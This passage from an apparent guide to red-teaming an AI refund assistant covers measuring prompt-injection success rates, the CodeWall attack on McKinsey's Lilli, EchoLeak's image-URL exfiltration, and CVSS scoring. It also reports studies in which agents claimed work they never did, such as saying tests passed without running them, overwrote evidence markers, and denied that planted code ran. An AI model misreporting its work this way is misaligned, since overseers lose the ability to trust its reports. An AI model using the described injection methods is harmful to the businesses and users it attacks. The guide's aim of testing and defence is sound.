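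### Whether an attack carries over to another model

Hofer and colleagues tested whether attacks found on a cheap model can be reused on the real target. They took GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The attacks succeeded between 22 and 36 per cent of the time on larger models from the same family, but less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest success rate on another company's model was 7.7 per cent, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

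This experiment covers one method and one source model. Chen and colleagues had more success with AutoInject, which they trained on GPT-5-nano, but the results varied widely. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacks worked 1.7 per cent of the time on a set of banking tasks with a single attacker goal, and 55.8 per cent on eight task pairs from all four domains. With so few tasks, the choice of task can affect the success rate as much as the choice of model.

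The copy of the refund assistant should therefore run the same version of the same model as the live one. If the provider replaces that version, the tester should search again, because old attacks may fail on the new model and new ones may succeed. A real attacker can search well without a copy of the shop's system, since anyone can usually rent the same model and build a rough imitation around it. Searches that use only queries also work on finished products. Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* that they used such a search to assess 942 commercial agents, and that vendors confirmed over 70 flaws.

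### Agents that also probe the software

The tools described so far all vary the text that the model reads. They are unlikely to find the ticket system's flaw in handling forged staff messages or the refund tool's failure to check for returns, because both flaws are in the software and exist however the email is worded.

An agent with more freedom could find both. It could read the shop's code, send crafted calls to the refund tool and try unusual email formats on the ticket system before writing any text for the model. It would also see error messages and log entries, which often show why an attempt failed. Neither Hofer and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested an agent of this kind, so their success rates don't apply to it.

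The same freedom makes such an agent harder to contain. It would be more like the models that reached real organisations in 2026 than a tool that can only send email, so it would need new rules and a stricter environment.

It would also need wider permission. OpenAI's *Red teaming* tells users of the company's testing service to submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test. They also need OpenAI's written permission before using the service to look for flaws in open-source or other third-party code. The shop should therefore ask about the open-source components in its own code.

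As a cautious compromise, the tester can let the agent read the shop's code but not run anything. The agent can then suggest weaknesses, such as the missing check for returns, and the tester can try each one by hand on the copy. Some of the suggested faults will probably not exist, but checking them takes the tester a few emails and an hour or two.

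## Establishing that an attack worked, and how often

Suppose the attacking tool tries 2,000 emails on the copy of the refund assistant and lists 31 as successful. To interpret this number, the shop needs to know what the tool counted as a success and how often each of those 31 emails would work again.

The success check is the rule or program that decides whether an attempted attack worked. For this check, a tester can inspect the system's state after the attempt, watch for a canary, or ask another language model to judge the result.

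| Success check | What it examines in the refund test | How it can report a success that never happened | How it can miss a real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| System state | The ledger and the returns records, before and after the email | The rule is too loose and counts a legitimate refund | The rule demands more than the attacker needs |
| Canary | Outgoing mail, for a planted delivery code | The code got there some other way | The assistant leaks a record but leaves out the code |
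| Model as judge | The assistant's reply and tool calls | The assistant promises a refund and never issues it | The assistant pays, then writes a refusal |

### Inspecting the system's state

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took the first approach for the simulated workplaces that Hofer and colleagues later attacked. Each workplace stores its emails, files and transactions as data. Each attacker goal has a short function that compares the data before and after the run and returns success or failure. The researchers chose not to use a language model to judge success because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the evaluator.

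For the refund assistant, the function would check whether the assistant had issued a new refund on the test order with no return on record. The tester should try the function on known cases before the first attack. It should return "failure" for a refund that follows a genuine return, and "success" for a forbidden refund that the tester makes through the assistant's own account.

A yes-or-no check can miss a partial success. One attack goal in AgentDojo is to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent never did both, so the attack scored 0 per cent, but it often did one, and either would harm a real user. Wang and colleagues criticise most of the benchmarks they reviewed for such coarse checks. A tester can avoid this by checking each effect separately.

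Recording near misses separately also helps. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict measure, which counts only attacks that achieve the attacker's goal with the right details, and a relaxed one, which also counts attempts with wrong or incomplete details. If an email makes the refund assistant request $101 and the tool's code rejects the request, the attack passes the relaxed measure but fails the strict one, because no unauthorised refund was made.

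Coded checks give consistent answers, but the answers can be consistently wrong. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a serious error in Agent Security Bench, another set of tests. The benchmark counted an attack as successful if the agent used the attacker's tool, but it also forced that tool into the agent's selection. Once the agent could choose its own tools, the success rate fell from about 70 to 9 per cent. The same paper found AgentDojo's checks on the user's task too strict. One of them failed an agent that had sent the right message, because the recipient's inbox had gained more than one. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* also reports fixing various bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

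### Watching for a canary

Leaking a record doesn't change the database, so checking the refund ledger would miss the leak. The tester can instead search outgoing mail for the planted delivery codes to see whether one customer's code was sent to another.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a similar marker in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*. They gave agents a routine data task in a folder that contained a planted program. If the agent's commands loaded the program, the program wrote a marker file, and a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to that file. The planted program ran in 62 of 90 trials.

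A check based on the marker alone agreed with the full logs in 89 of the 90 trials. In the remaining trial, the agent avoided the planted program and then wrote its own report in the marker's place, so the check recorded a successful attack even though the program never ran. In 10 of the 62 trials where the program ran, the agent later deleted or overwrote the marker, and a tester who looked only at the final folder could have concluded that the program never ran. The shop should therefore search the mail server's log, which the assistant cannot edit, instead of the assistant's sent folder.

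A missing canary code is weaker evidence that nothing leaked than a code in the wrong place is that something did. The assistant might reveal a customer's address but leave out the delivery code, so the shop should plant a different canary in each field that matters.

### False reports of success

Neither check relies on the assistant's own account of what it did. A model writes that account by continuing the text in front of it, so after a refund request that appears to have approval, it may write "your refund is on its way" whether or not it has called the refund tool. *HINTBench* (2026), which studies agents' mistakes when nobody is attacking them, has a category for this. In one of its examples, an agent tells the customer that an order has been submitted when it is still a draft.

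Misleading reports from agents are common in at least one kind of work, reviewing files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 recent models to review sets of files. The instructions did not encourage the agents to lie. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though seeing one line counted as opening it. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap.

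*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that declared "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. An agent in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) did most of the work but sent its changes to the wrong branch of the project, then reported that it was done. The equivalent for the shop would be a real refund on the wrong order, so the state check must look at the order number as well as the amount.

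Agents also leave out or deny things that happened. Of the 62 trials in which the planted program ran, 49 ended without any mention of the security problem. Three final reports denied that the program had run, including one from a trial where the logs recorded 19 executions.

The attacking tool may also be an agent, and the tester should be just as suspicious of its summary. If the tool reports trying 40 variants and obtaining three refunds, the tester should count the variants in the mail server's log and the refunds in the ledger.

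### Asking a model to judge

Hofer and colleagues compared a judge model's verdicts with AgentDojo's coded checks. The judge, GPT-5-mini, marked every attack that had worked as successful, but it also marked many that had failed as successful. Of the attacks it marked as successful against the small model Qwen3-4B, 52.3 per cent had worked, compared with only 29.4 per cent of those against GPT-5.

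The judge's overall accuracy gives the opposite impression, at 53.1 per cent on Qwen3-4B and 85.9 per cent on GPT-5. Accuracy was higher on GPT-5 because most attacks on it failed and the judge recognised most of the failures. The published percentages imply that, of every 100 attacks on GPT-5, about 6 worked and the judge counted about 20 as successes. On Qwen3-4B, about 51 worked and the judge counted about 98, so its verdict of success there was almost no evidence that an attack had worked. An owner who reads that a judge is "86 per cent accurate" should ask how many of its reported successes were real.

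The judge's instructions explain much of this. It received only the agent's first response, with instructions to reward partial progress and clear intent, and to give top marks to an agent that explicitly committed itself to the attacker's goal. Scoring this way is reasonable for guiding a search but wrong for counting successes. An email that makes the refund assistant promise $80 could score 9 out of 10 even if the ledger records no refund.

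For some effects, the tester has no good alternative to a judge. If the assistant paraphrases its internal notes about a customer, for example, the ledger doesn't change and no planted code appears. Smyth and colleagues handled a similar problem by using ordinary code to establish which files the agent had opened. They gave the judge this list and the agent's finished work, and had it decide only what the agent had claimed about its review. The shop could likewise give its judge the internal notes and the assistant's reply, but not the attack email, and ask whether the reply reveals anything from the notes. A person should read every reply that the judge flags and a random sample of the others.

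### From one success to a rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts made under stated conditions that pass the success check. The tool's 31 successes in 2,000 emails do not give a useful rate, because the tool kept rewriting its emails. The ratio mixes clumsy early versions with better later ones and depends on when the tool stopped.

To measure a rate, the tester picks one finished email and sends it a fixed number of times, restoring the copy before each attempt. Earlier results for that email should not count, because the tester chose it for having worked and some of its success may have been luck. CAISI took a similar precaution by developing attacks on some tasks and measuring them on others. If the email obtains 9 refunds in 50 new attempts, its measured rate is 18 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard calculation, gives a plausible range of about 10 to 31 per cent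 for the true rate.

An attacker who can try again for free cares more about success within $N$ attempts, the chance that at least one of them works. Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt works. It fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } N) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If an email obtains a refund from the assistant 2 per cent of the time, ten attempts give the attacker an 18 per cent chance of at least one refund, 35 attempts give about 51 per cent, and 200 attempts give about 98 per cent ($1-0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$). An attacker could send 200 emails in an afternoon, so a 2 per cent success rate does not mean the assistant is safe.

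The tester can use the same formula to plan the live test, which allows ten emails. If the email that produced 9 refunds in 50 attempts really works only 10 per cent of the time, sending it ten times still gives a 65 per cent chance of at least one refund, which is all the tester needs. This assumes that the live assistant behaves like the copy.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of working and that the result of one doesn't affect the others. Repeated attempts on one task often break the second condition because the email, the order, the system prompt and any filter stay the same, and only the model's random choice of words varies. If a filter blocks the email once, it will probably block it 200 times.

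Suppose a tester writes 100 versions of the email, of which two always work and 98 never do. An attacker who picks one version at random and sends it 200 times has a 2 per cent chance of getting a refund, while one who picks again at random before each attempt has a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one. The average success rate per attempt is 2 per cent in both cases, so a report that gives a figure for 200 attempts must explain what changed between attempts.

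Averaging over unequal tasks causes a related error. If the assistant can be tricked into issuing a refund in 4 per cent of attempts but never into revealing a customer's record, the average is 2 per cent, and the formula predicts 98 per cent success within 200 attempts. In fact the refund attack would almost certainly succeed and the other would always fail, so the average chance of success within 200 attempts is about 50 per cent. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, putting their average into the formula overstates the average chance of success within several attempts. Here it also hides that the refund attack is nearly certain to work.

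CAISI staff tried five attacker goals on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent for one attempt and 80 per cent after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the rate after 25 would be almost 100 per cent, so some goals must have stayed hard however often the testers tried. CAISI recommends looking at each goal's rate separately, partly because the goals differ greatly in the harm they would cause.

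### The two figures for GPT-5

Hofer and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.7 per cent for their universal attacks on GPT-5, and a 30 per cent success rate within four attempts. The two figures must measure different things. If each attempt had a 4.7 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of four worked could not exceed the sum of their separate chances, 18.8 per cent, even if the attempts were not independent.

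The experimental procedure suggests how the two measures are defined. Each task pair had four searches, and each resulting attack was tried six times, giving 24 trials per pair. The attack success rate is the share of trials that worked. Success within four attempts seems to treat a whole search as one attempt and to count a pair as a success if any of its 24 trials worked. The paper does not state this last rule, but this interpretation removes the contradiction.

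If all the task pairs had been equally vulnerable, 24 independent trials per pair, each with a 4.7 per cent chance of success, would have broken nearly 70 per cent of them. Only 30 per cent broke, so the successes were concentrated in some of the pairs. On those pairs, the attacks must have worked about 16 per cent of the time. The attacks tailored to individual pairs had almost the same overall success rate, 4.5 per cent, but broke only about 14 per cent of the pairs. On those pairs, they worked about 32 per cent of the time.

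An attacker may have to send many more than four emails to match a reported success rate of "30 per cent within four attempts", because each search may have tried dozens of texts on the model before producing its final attack. Someone without a private copy to practise on would have to send those texts to the shop's live assistant too, where the shop might notice them.

### What zero successes can rule out

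Sometimes no attack works. That does not mean that the true rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an attack fails in all 300 trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its success rate is 0.99 per cent. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing 300 failures.

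An attack that fails in a few trials may still succeed fairly often. In the experiment with the planted program, GPT-6 Astra was the only one of 15 models that never ran it, but it had only six trials. Even if those trials were equivalent, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound on how often it would run the program is 39 per cent.

The 300 trials must also be independent. If the tester sent 30 versions of an email ten times each, and each version either always works or never does, the sample contains only 30 useful results and the bound is almost 10 per cent. The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) examined nine benchmarks and found that a large sample can still be narrow.

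Even a good bound may not reassure the shop much. A run of 300 failures barely excludes a true success rate of 1 per cent, and at that rate an attacker who sends 200 emails has an 87 per cent chance of a refund. To show with the same confidence that 200 emails would succeed less than 10 per cent of the time, the tester would need about 5,700 trials without a single success, but the rules of engagement allow only 2,000 emails in total. Making the refund tool check for a return would be much easier than proving by sampling that nobody can fool the model.

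### The minimum record

Another tester should be able to repeat the measurement, or at least check it on paper. That takes six pieces of information:

- The exact version of the model, the provider that served it and the date. The versions of the application and any public benchmark belong here too. AgentDojo had 629 security tests in 2024, whereas *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 in version 1.2.1, so two results "on AgentDojo" may come from different tests.
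- The settings, including the system prompt, the permissions, the limits on tools and any control over randomness or reasoning effort. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default system prompt, but the agent had often put off payments because it lacked details. The researchers switched to a prompt that told the agent it had enough information to act.
- The inputs, meaning every email exactly as the assistant received it, with its headers and the earlier messages in the thread.
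- The tool calls, with their values, results and times. The assistant's replies belong beside them, so that a reader can spot false reports.
- The state before and after each attempt, here the ledger, the returns records and the outgoing mail, together with the code of the success check. If a model acted as judge, the record needs its version and instructions.
- The number of trials, including failures, refusals and any runs that the tester left out or repeated. Smyth and colleagues disclose, for example, that they repeated eight runs which had produced no review.

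A second tester who follows this record will not get the same result on every attempt. If the first tester obtained 9 refunds in 50 attempts and the second obtains 6 in 50, the difference could easily be chance. If the second obtains none in 50, something has probably changed, and the recorded versions and settings can help identify what.

Model providers retire old versions, and then nobody can repeat the test exactly. But the stored emails, tool calls and ledger entries will still show that the assistant refunded $80 for an order that nobody had returned.

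## Turning an exploit into a statement of business impact

An $80 refund in the ledger proves that the attack on the refund assistant works. The shop's managers will then want to know what the attack could cost them. That depends on how often an attacker could repeat it, how soon somebody would notice and what else the attacker could reach, as well as the refund amount. Testers can easily exaggerate the attacker's reach by describing everything an attacker could have accessed as if the attacker had taken it.

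### Reachable, accessed, copied and changeable

Data is reachable if the exploit would let an attacker read it, and changeable if the attacker could alter or delete it. The attacker accesses data by reading it, and copies it out by moving it somewhere the owner doesn't control.

| | Example from the refund assistant | Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | The search tool's account can open every customer's file | The account's permissions | Confidentiality: how many customers an attacker could expose |
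| Accessed | The assistant opens a planted customer's file | The database's log of what it returned | Legal duty: with a real file, the shop might have to notify the customer |
| Copied out | A planted delivery code arrives in an outside mailbox | The mail server's log | Confidentiality: the shop has lost control of the data |
| Changeable | The assistant can add refunds to the ledger | One refund on a test order | Money, and also service if an attacker could cancel orders |

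Unauthorised access to a few records can matter more legally than a flaw that exposes many records nobody has opened. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, counts unauthorised access to personal data as a breach even if nobody copies the data. If the search tool could open every file but nobody has used it to do so, the shop needs to fix it urgently but probably doesn't have to notify customers.

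Access and copying are hard to separate when an attacker works over the internet, because anything the attacker reads has been sent to the attacker's machine. The shop should therefore ask the tester which copies remain and where, including any held by the attacking tool's model provider.

To prove that data can be changed, a tester has to change some of it. The tester can do this safely by altering a planted record and then restoring it.

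### The attack on Lilli

McKinsey, the consulting firm, built Lilli for its own staff, who use it to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. On 28 February 2026, an automated agent belonging to CodeWall, a security startup, attacked Lilli without a password or inside knowledge. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how:

1. The agent found public documentation for over 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests. Twenty-two of them required no login.
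2. One of the 22 saved users' search queries in a database. Its code handled the values in each request safely but copied the names of the fields straight into a database command, which made SQL injection possible.
3. The database's error messages repeated those names, which gave the fault away. Over 15 more attempts the messages revealed how the command was built, and then live data came back.
4. The agent combined the injection with a second fault and read individual employees' search histories.

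CodeWall says the agent had "full read and write access to the entire production database" within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 of tokens. CodeWall says it found 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, 3.68 million passages of stored research and 95 configurations containing system prompts and model settings.

The large numbers are claims about what was reachable. Reading 46.5 million messages in two hours would mean reading almost 6,500 a second, which is hard to believe of an attack that needed 15 attempts to return anything, so the figure is much more likely to be a count of database rows. Such a count is useful, but it can differ from the number of people. CodeWall describes the 57,000 accounts as "every employee on the platform" although it puts McKinsey's workforce at about 43,000, so some accounts may belong to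 former staff or to nobody.

CodeWall says the agent also accessed some data, including at least one real employee identifier and some search histories. CodeWall doesn't say how many chat messages it read, or whether it kept or deleted the data it retrieved. It says an attacker could have rewritten the system prompts, but it doesn't report changing any.

Even what was reachable is in dispute. CodeWall says the file names were sensitive in themselves and came with download addresses. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes a list of 728,000 file names and quotes a person close to McKinsey who said the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk". The two sides could have settled this by having McKinsey plant a harmless file for CodeWall to try to download.

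### McKinsey's answer

CodeWall alerted McKinsey on 1 March and says McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. In a statement on 11 March, McKinsey (2026) said it had fixed the problem within hours. It also said that its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by the researcher or any other unauthorised party.

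McKinsey's statement mentions only client data, so it contradicts CodeWall's account less than it seems to. It could be true even if the agent read employees' search histories and Lilli's system prompts. The chat messages are harder to reconcile with the statement, because CodeWall says staff used them to discuss client work. If both companies are right, the agent probably read few or none of them.

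The strength of a "no evidence" finding depends on the logs. Finding nothing would be strong evidence that nobody had read client data if Lilli's database recorded every query and its result, but would mean little if it recorded only errors. In its statement, McKinsey didn't say which logs the investigators had or how far back they went, and Lilli had been in use for over two years. An owner who makes a similar statement should include which logs were available and the period they covered.

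Other accounts of the case omit these distinctions. Milliman, a consulting firm, wrote that the agent extracted all 46.5 million messages and the credentials of 57,000 users, although CodeWall had claimed access to accounts, not passwords. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) errs in McKinsey's favour by changing "no evidence" of access to "no client data was compromised".

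### Kiledjian's criticisms and CodeWall's reply

In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian accepts that CodeWall probably found a serious flaw. He notes that the attack is technically plausible and that McKinsey acknowledged and fixed the problem. His objections concern CodeWall's evidence, whether it had permission, and the speed of publication. He has no inside knowledge of the case.

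CodeWall's post contains no screenshots, attack text or hashes (digital fingerprints for verifying files later). Kiledjian complains that readers can't tell whether the figures are records the agent retrieved or row counts, and that the post doesn't distinguish between data that was reachable, accessed and exfiltrated. He also doubts the two-hour claim, since this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly.

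The missing proof weakens the public post, but not necessarily the private report. McKinsey asked CodeWall for detailed evidence on 2 March and may well have received it. Publishing screenshots of staff conversations would itself have caused harm, but CodeWall could have explained how it counted the messages without exposing anyone.

The dispute about permission is harder to resolve. CodeWall relied on McKinsey's public disclosure policy. Kiledjian replies that nobody has confirmed whether the policy covered Lilli's live systems, and that such a policy is not blanket permission to explore a production database. Price told The Stack that the policy "(in our view) counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". He also said that CodeWall requested safe harbor when it reported the flaw, which was after the attack had ended.

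Even if the policy allowed testing, the agent may have gone further than it needed to. CodeWall says it limited access to the minimum necessary to confirm each flaw, determine its scope and impact, and document the evidence. But a tester could justify reading a great deal of data to determine "scope and impact". The refund test's rules would have required a tester to stop at the first real employee identifier. CodeWall's agent continued until it had established the full scale. But CodeWall told the Financial Times that once the agent had discovered the problems, it reported them and stopped trying to access files.

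Kiledjian also objects to CodeWall using the agent's choice of its own target as a selling point. The agent seems to have chosen less independently than the post suggests. Price told The Stack that he had prompted a model to find high-profile organisations with public disclosure policies, so a person set the criteria and can be held accountable for the result.

CodeWall published on 9 March, nine days after finding the flaw. Kiledjian thinks this left too little time to finish a forensic review, look for similar faults and check whether anyone else had got in earlier. Price replies that McKinsey's team read the post, amended it and agreed the date. If so, McKinsey shares responsibility for the timing, and the complaint that CodeWall rushed is much weaker. In its comment to The Stack, McKinsey neither confirmed nor denied Price's account. Agreeing to the date also wouldn't mean that McKinsey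 endorsed the figures.

CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the McKinsey attack sound dramatic. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* calls the attack a calling card for a company that sells automated security testing. That October, CodeWall officially launched with $4 million in new funding, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* describes the attack as a demonstration of the product.

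### An old fault with new consequences

The attack on Lilli used SQL injection and did not require deceiving a language model. CodeWall, Kiledjian and The Decoder agree that SQL injection has been around since the 1990s and that the remedies for Lilli's faults were ordinary ones, such as requiring a login and building database commands safely.

The possible consequences were less ordinary, because the database also held Lilli's system prompts. Besides falsifying records, as in any company database, an attacker with write access could have changed the instructions behind the answers that tens of thousands of consultants received. CodeWall suggests that the attacker could have skewed financial advice, removed safety rules or made Lilli insert confidential information into text that consultants would later send to clients.

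These scenarios are plausible, but CodeWall tested none of them. To estimate the financial loss, McKinsey would need proof of a successful write to a test prompt, an estimate of how many people would act on the altered answers, and a realistic detection time. CodeWall says that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", which would make detection very slow. Kiledjian objects, surely correctly, that this depends on whether the owner logs database changes and keeps old versions of its prompts. An owner can test detection in an afternoon by changing a harmless prompt and seeing whether anyone notices.

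The refund assistant would be badly exposed to the same fault. Someone who could delete the sentence about returned goods from its system prompt might get the assistant to refund any order up to $100 for anyone who asked, without a forged approval. The shop can prevent this by giving the assistant's database account read-only access to the prompt.

### EchoLeak: a leak that ran through the model

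Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), from the security group Aim Labs, shows how an outsider could get this data by sending an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, the model followed the instructions inside. It put private data into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image, without the employee having to click on anything.

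*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes the attack as a chain of bypasses of conventional protections, including a link filter and a list of sites the browser could contact. But those bypasses would have leaked nothing if the model hadn't combined an outsider's instructions with the employee's private data. Willison (2025) sees the same cause in a dozen earlier products, which all gave a model private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

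Ravia says that the attack could leak anything in the model's context, meaning the text given to the model, such as the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched. This is less than everything the employee could open. He also distinguishes organisations that were at risk from those that were affected. He thinks most Copilot customers were very likely at risk, but Microsoft confirmed to Aim Labs that none were affected.

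TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and told customers in its advisory that they didn't need to do anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finalised the patch in May and the researchers published in June. The repair took months, compared with about a day for Lilli's open endpoints. Changing what a model does with other people's emails is probably slower work than adding a missing login.

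### An impact statement for the refund assistant

To write its own impact statement, the shop needs results from the test and facts from its own business. Suppose the false approval works in 9 of 50 fresh attempts on the copy, and once on the live assistant. The payment provider's test service rejects a second refund on the same order, so the finance department was right about that. An attacker can still place more orders. Finance compares refunds with returned goods at the end of each month. The tester could then write:

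> A stranger can get the support assistant to refund an order without returning the goods. The refund tool limits each refund to $100, and the payment provider allows one full refund per order. The attack email worked in 9 of 50 attempts on a copy of the assistant, and got an $80 refund from the live assistant on the third attempt. Finance checks refunds against returns once a month, so the fraud could continue for 30 days. In that time, an attacker who placed five $100 orders a day and sent up to ten emails about each could collect about $12,900. We guessed the number of orders and assumed that attempts are independent, that $100 orders behave like the $80 orders we tested, and that neither staff nor a fraud filter steps in earlier. We did not look for past fraud of this kind or try to open customers' files.

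The attacker places 150 orders in 30 days. If one email works 18 per cent of the time, the repeated-attempt formula gives an 86 per cent chance that at least one of ten will. Multiplying 150 orders by $100 and by 0.86 gives about $12,900. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| None | $12,900 |
| The email works 10 per cent of the time | $9,800 |
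| The email works 31 per cent of the time | $14,600 |
| The attacker places 20 orders a day | $51,800 |
| The shop lowers the refund limit to $50 | $6,500 |
| Finance checks every week | $3,000 |

The success rate matters less than the shop might expect, because an attacker can simply send another email. Halving it to 9 per cent would still leave a loss of about $9,200. Checking refunds every week would help far more, and finance could start next Monday, though the lasting fix is still for the refund tool to check that the goods have been returned. The five orders a day is the least certain figure. The attacker has to pay for each order first and give a delivery address, which would discourage some people, but the test can't measure how many.

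The search tool belongs in a separate sentence. Nobody has tried to exploit it, so the report can claim only that customers' files are reachable.

A false promise can also cost the company money even if the ledger shows no entry. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) describes how Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. An attacker who tricked the refund assistant into making a promise would have a much weaker claim than that passenger, but an honest customer who received the same promise might have a claim as strong as his.

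### What severity scores capture and miss

Many security reports rate a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10. The base score in version 3.1, still widely used, adds two parts:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \big(1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big)$$

The first part measures how easy the attack is: $AV$ is where the attacker must be, $AC$ is the attack's complexity, $PR$ is the access rights it requires and $UI$ is whether a user has to do something. The second part measures possible damage to confidentiality ($C$), integrity ($I$, whether data stays correct) and availability ($A$). The scorer picks a category for each, such as "low" or "high", and the standard supplies the number. If the damage spreads beyond the flawed component's own security boundary, the scorer marks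 the "scope" as changed, which changes the impact formula and multiplies the sum of the two parts by 1.08. The final score is rounded up to one decimal place.

An attacker could exploit EchoLeak by sending an email, without needing an account or a click from the victim, so its exploitability is $8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89$. It does high damage to confidentiality and none to integrity or availability, so its impact is $6.42 \times 0.56 \approx 3.60$. The sum rounds up to 7.5, or "high", the score in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft gave the same flaw 9.3, or "critical" (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

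Both scores are calculated correctly. Microsoft marked the scope as changed, which alone would raise the score to 8.6, and rated the integrity damage as low instead of none, which accounts for the rest of the difference (Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces its ratings). Ravia went further and wrote of a "complete compromise" of data integrity, although the attack he describes extracts data without altering it. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) lists such differences of interpretation among the scoring system's known limitations.

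CVSS does capture how much an attacker needs before starting. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes a later Copilot flaw that also exposed private data but required the user to act. The flaw scores 7.1 and would score 8.2 without that requirement. This is a sensible way for an owner with a long list of flaws to tell them apart.

A base score measures what an attacker could reach and change, not what anyone has accessed or copied. EchoLeak would have scored 9.3 whether it had affected no customers or thousands. The score also doesn't predict whether anyone will exploit a flaw. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes another Copilot flaw with the same ratings and 9.3 score as EchoLeak, but a separate statistical model put the chance of anyone exploiting it within 30 days at about 0.5 per cent. An official fix was already available, which is probably part of the reason for the low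 estimate.

The refund attack shows how much CVSS can leave out. It works over the internet without special rights or any action by a user. It scores 5.3, or "medium", if the tester rates the damage to the ledger's integrity as low, and 7.5 if the tester rates it as high. Neither score depends directly on the $100 limit, the monthly check or how many orders an attacker could place. The success rate has little effect on the score because attack complexity has only two settings, and a tester could argue for either one when an email works 18 per cent of the time.

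Some attacks on LLM applications barely fit the categories. According to *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), version 3.1 cannot properly express an attack that floods a model with requests to run up the owner's bill, or one that traps an agent in a loop of tool calls. The paper describes version 4.0 as somewhat better suited to such systems.

Owners shouldn't wait for an official score before acting. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) cites research suggesting that about half of real-world exploits happen before a score is published. The refund assistant will probably never receive a public score, because it belongs to a single shop.

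A language model may not score findings reliably, even if the attacking tool already uses one to write the report. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested this on bug bounty reports, where GPT-4o was 49.58 per cent accurate and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did no better. In a few worked examples, a newer model with tools got all the arithmetic right, but the narrative of one report still misled it. The paper recommends that the model choose only the categories and that the formula be used to calculate the score. Some judgements also need facts that aren't in the report. For the refund assistant, the attack emails don't show that finance checks the ledger once a month, so someone has to ask finance.

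## Reporting and disclosing what was found

The shop now has a proof, a success rate and an estimate of the loss. Most of this should go in a private report to the shop, which commissioned the test and can repair its refund tool. But the ticket system that displays forged staff messages as genuine belongs to a vendor, whose other customers may have the same problem. The tester and the shop should report that fault privately to the vendor and agree with the vendor on when and how to publish it, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

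### The order of work

1. Stop. When the $80 refund appears in the ledger, the tester has the agreed proof and sends nothing more to the live assistant. Anthropic sets a similar limit in its bounty rules, which allow outsiders to exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove that it exists.
2. Secure the evidence. Before anyone changes the system, the tester copies the attack email, tool calls and ledger entries to encrypted storage and records a hash of each file.
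3. Notify the owner. The tester phones one of the shop's named contacts the same day, because the live assistant can still be fooled while someone writes the report. The shop may want to switch off the refund tool until then.
4. Identify other affected parties. The ticket vendor needs to know about the forged messages. The payment provider has nothing to repair, since it rejected the second refund.
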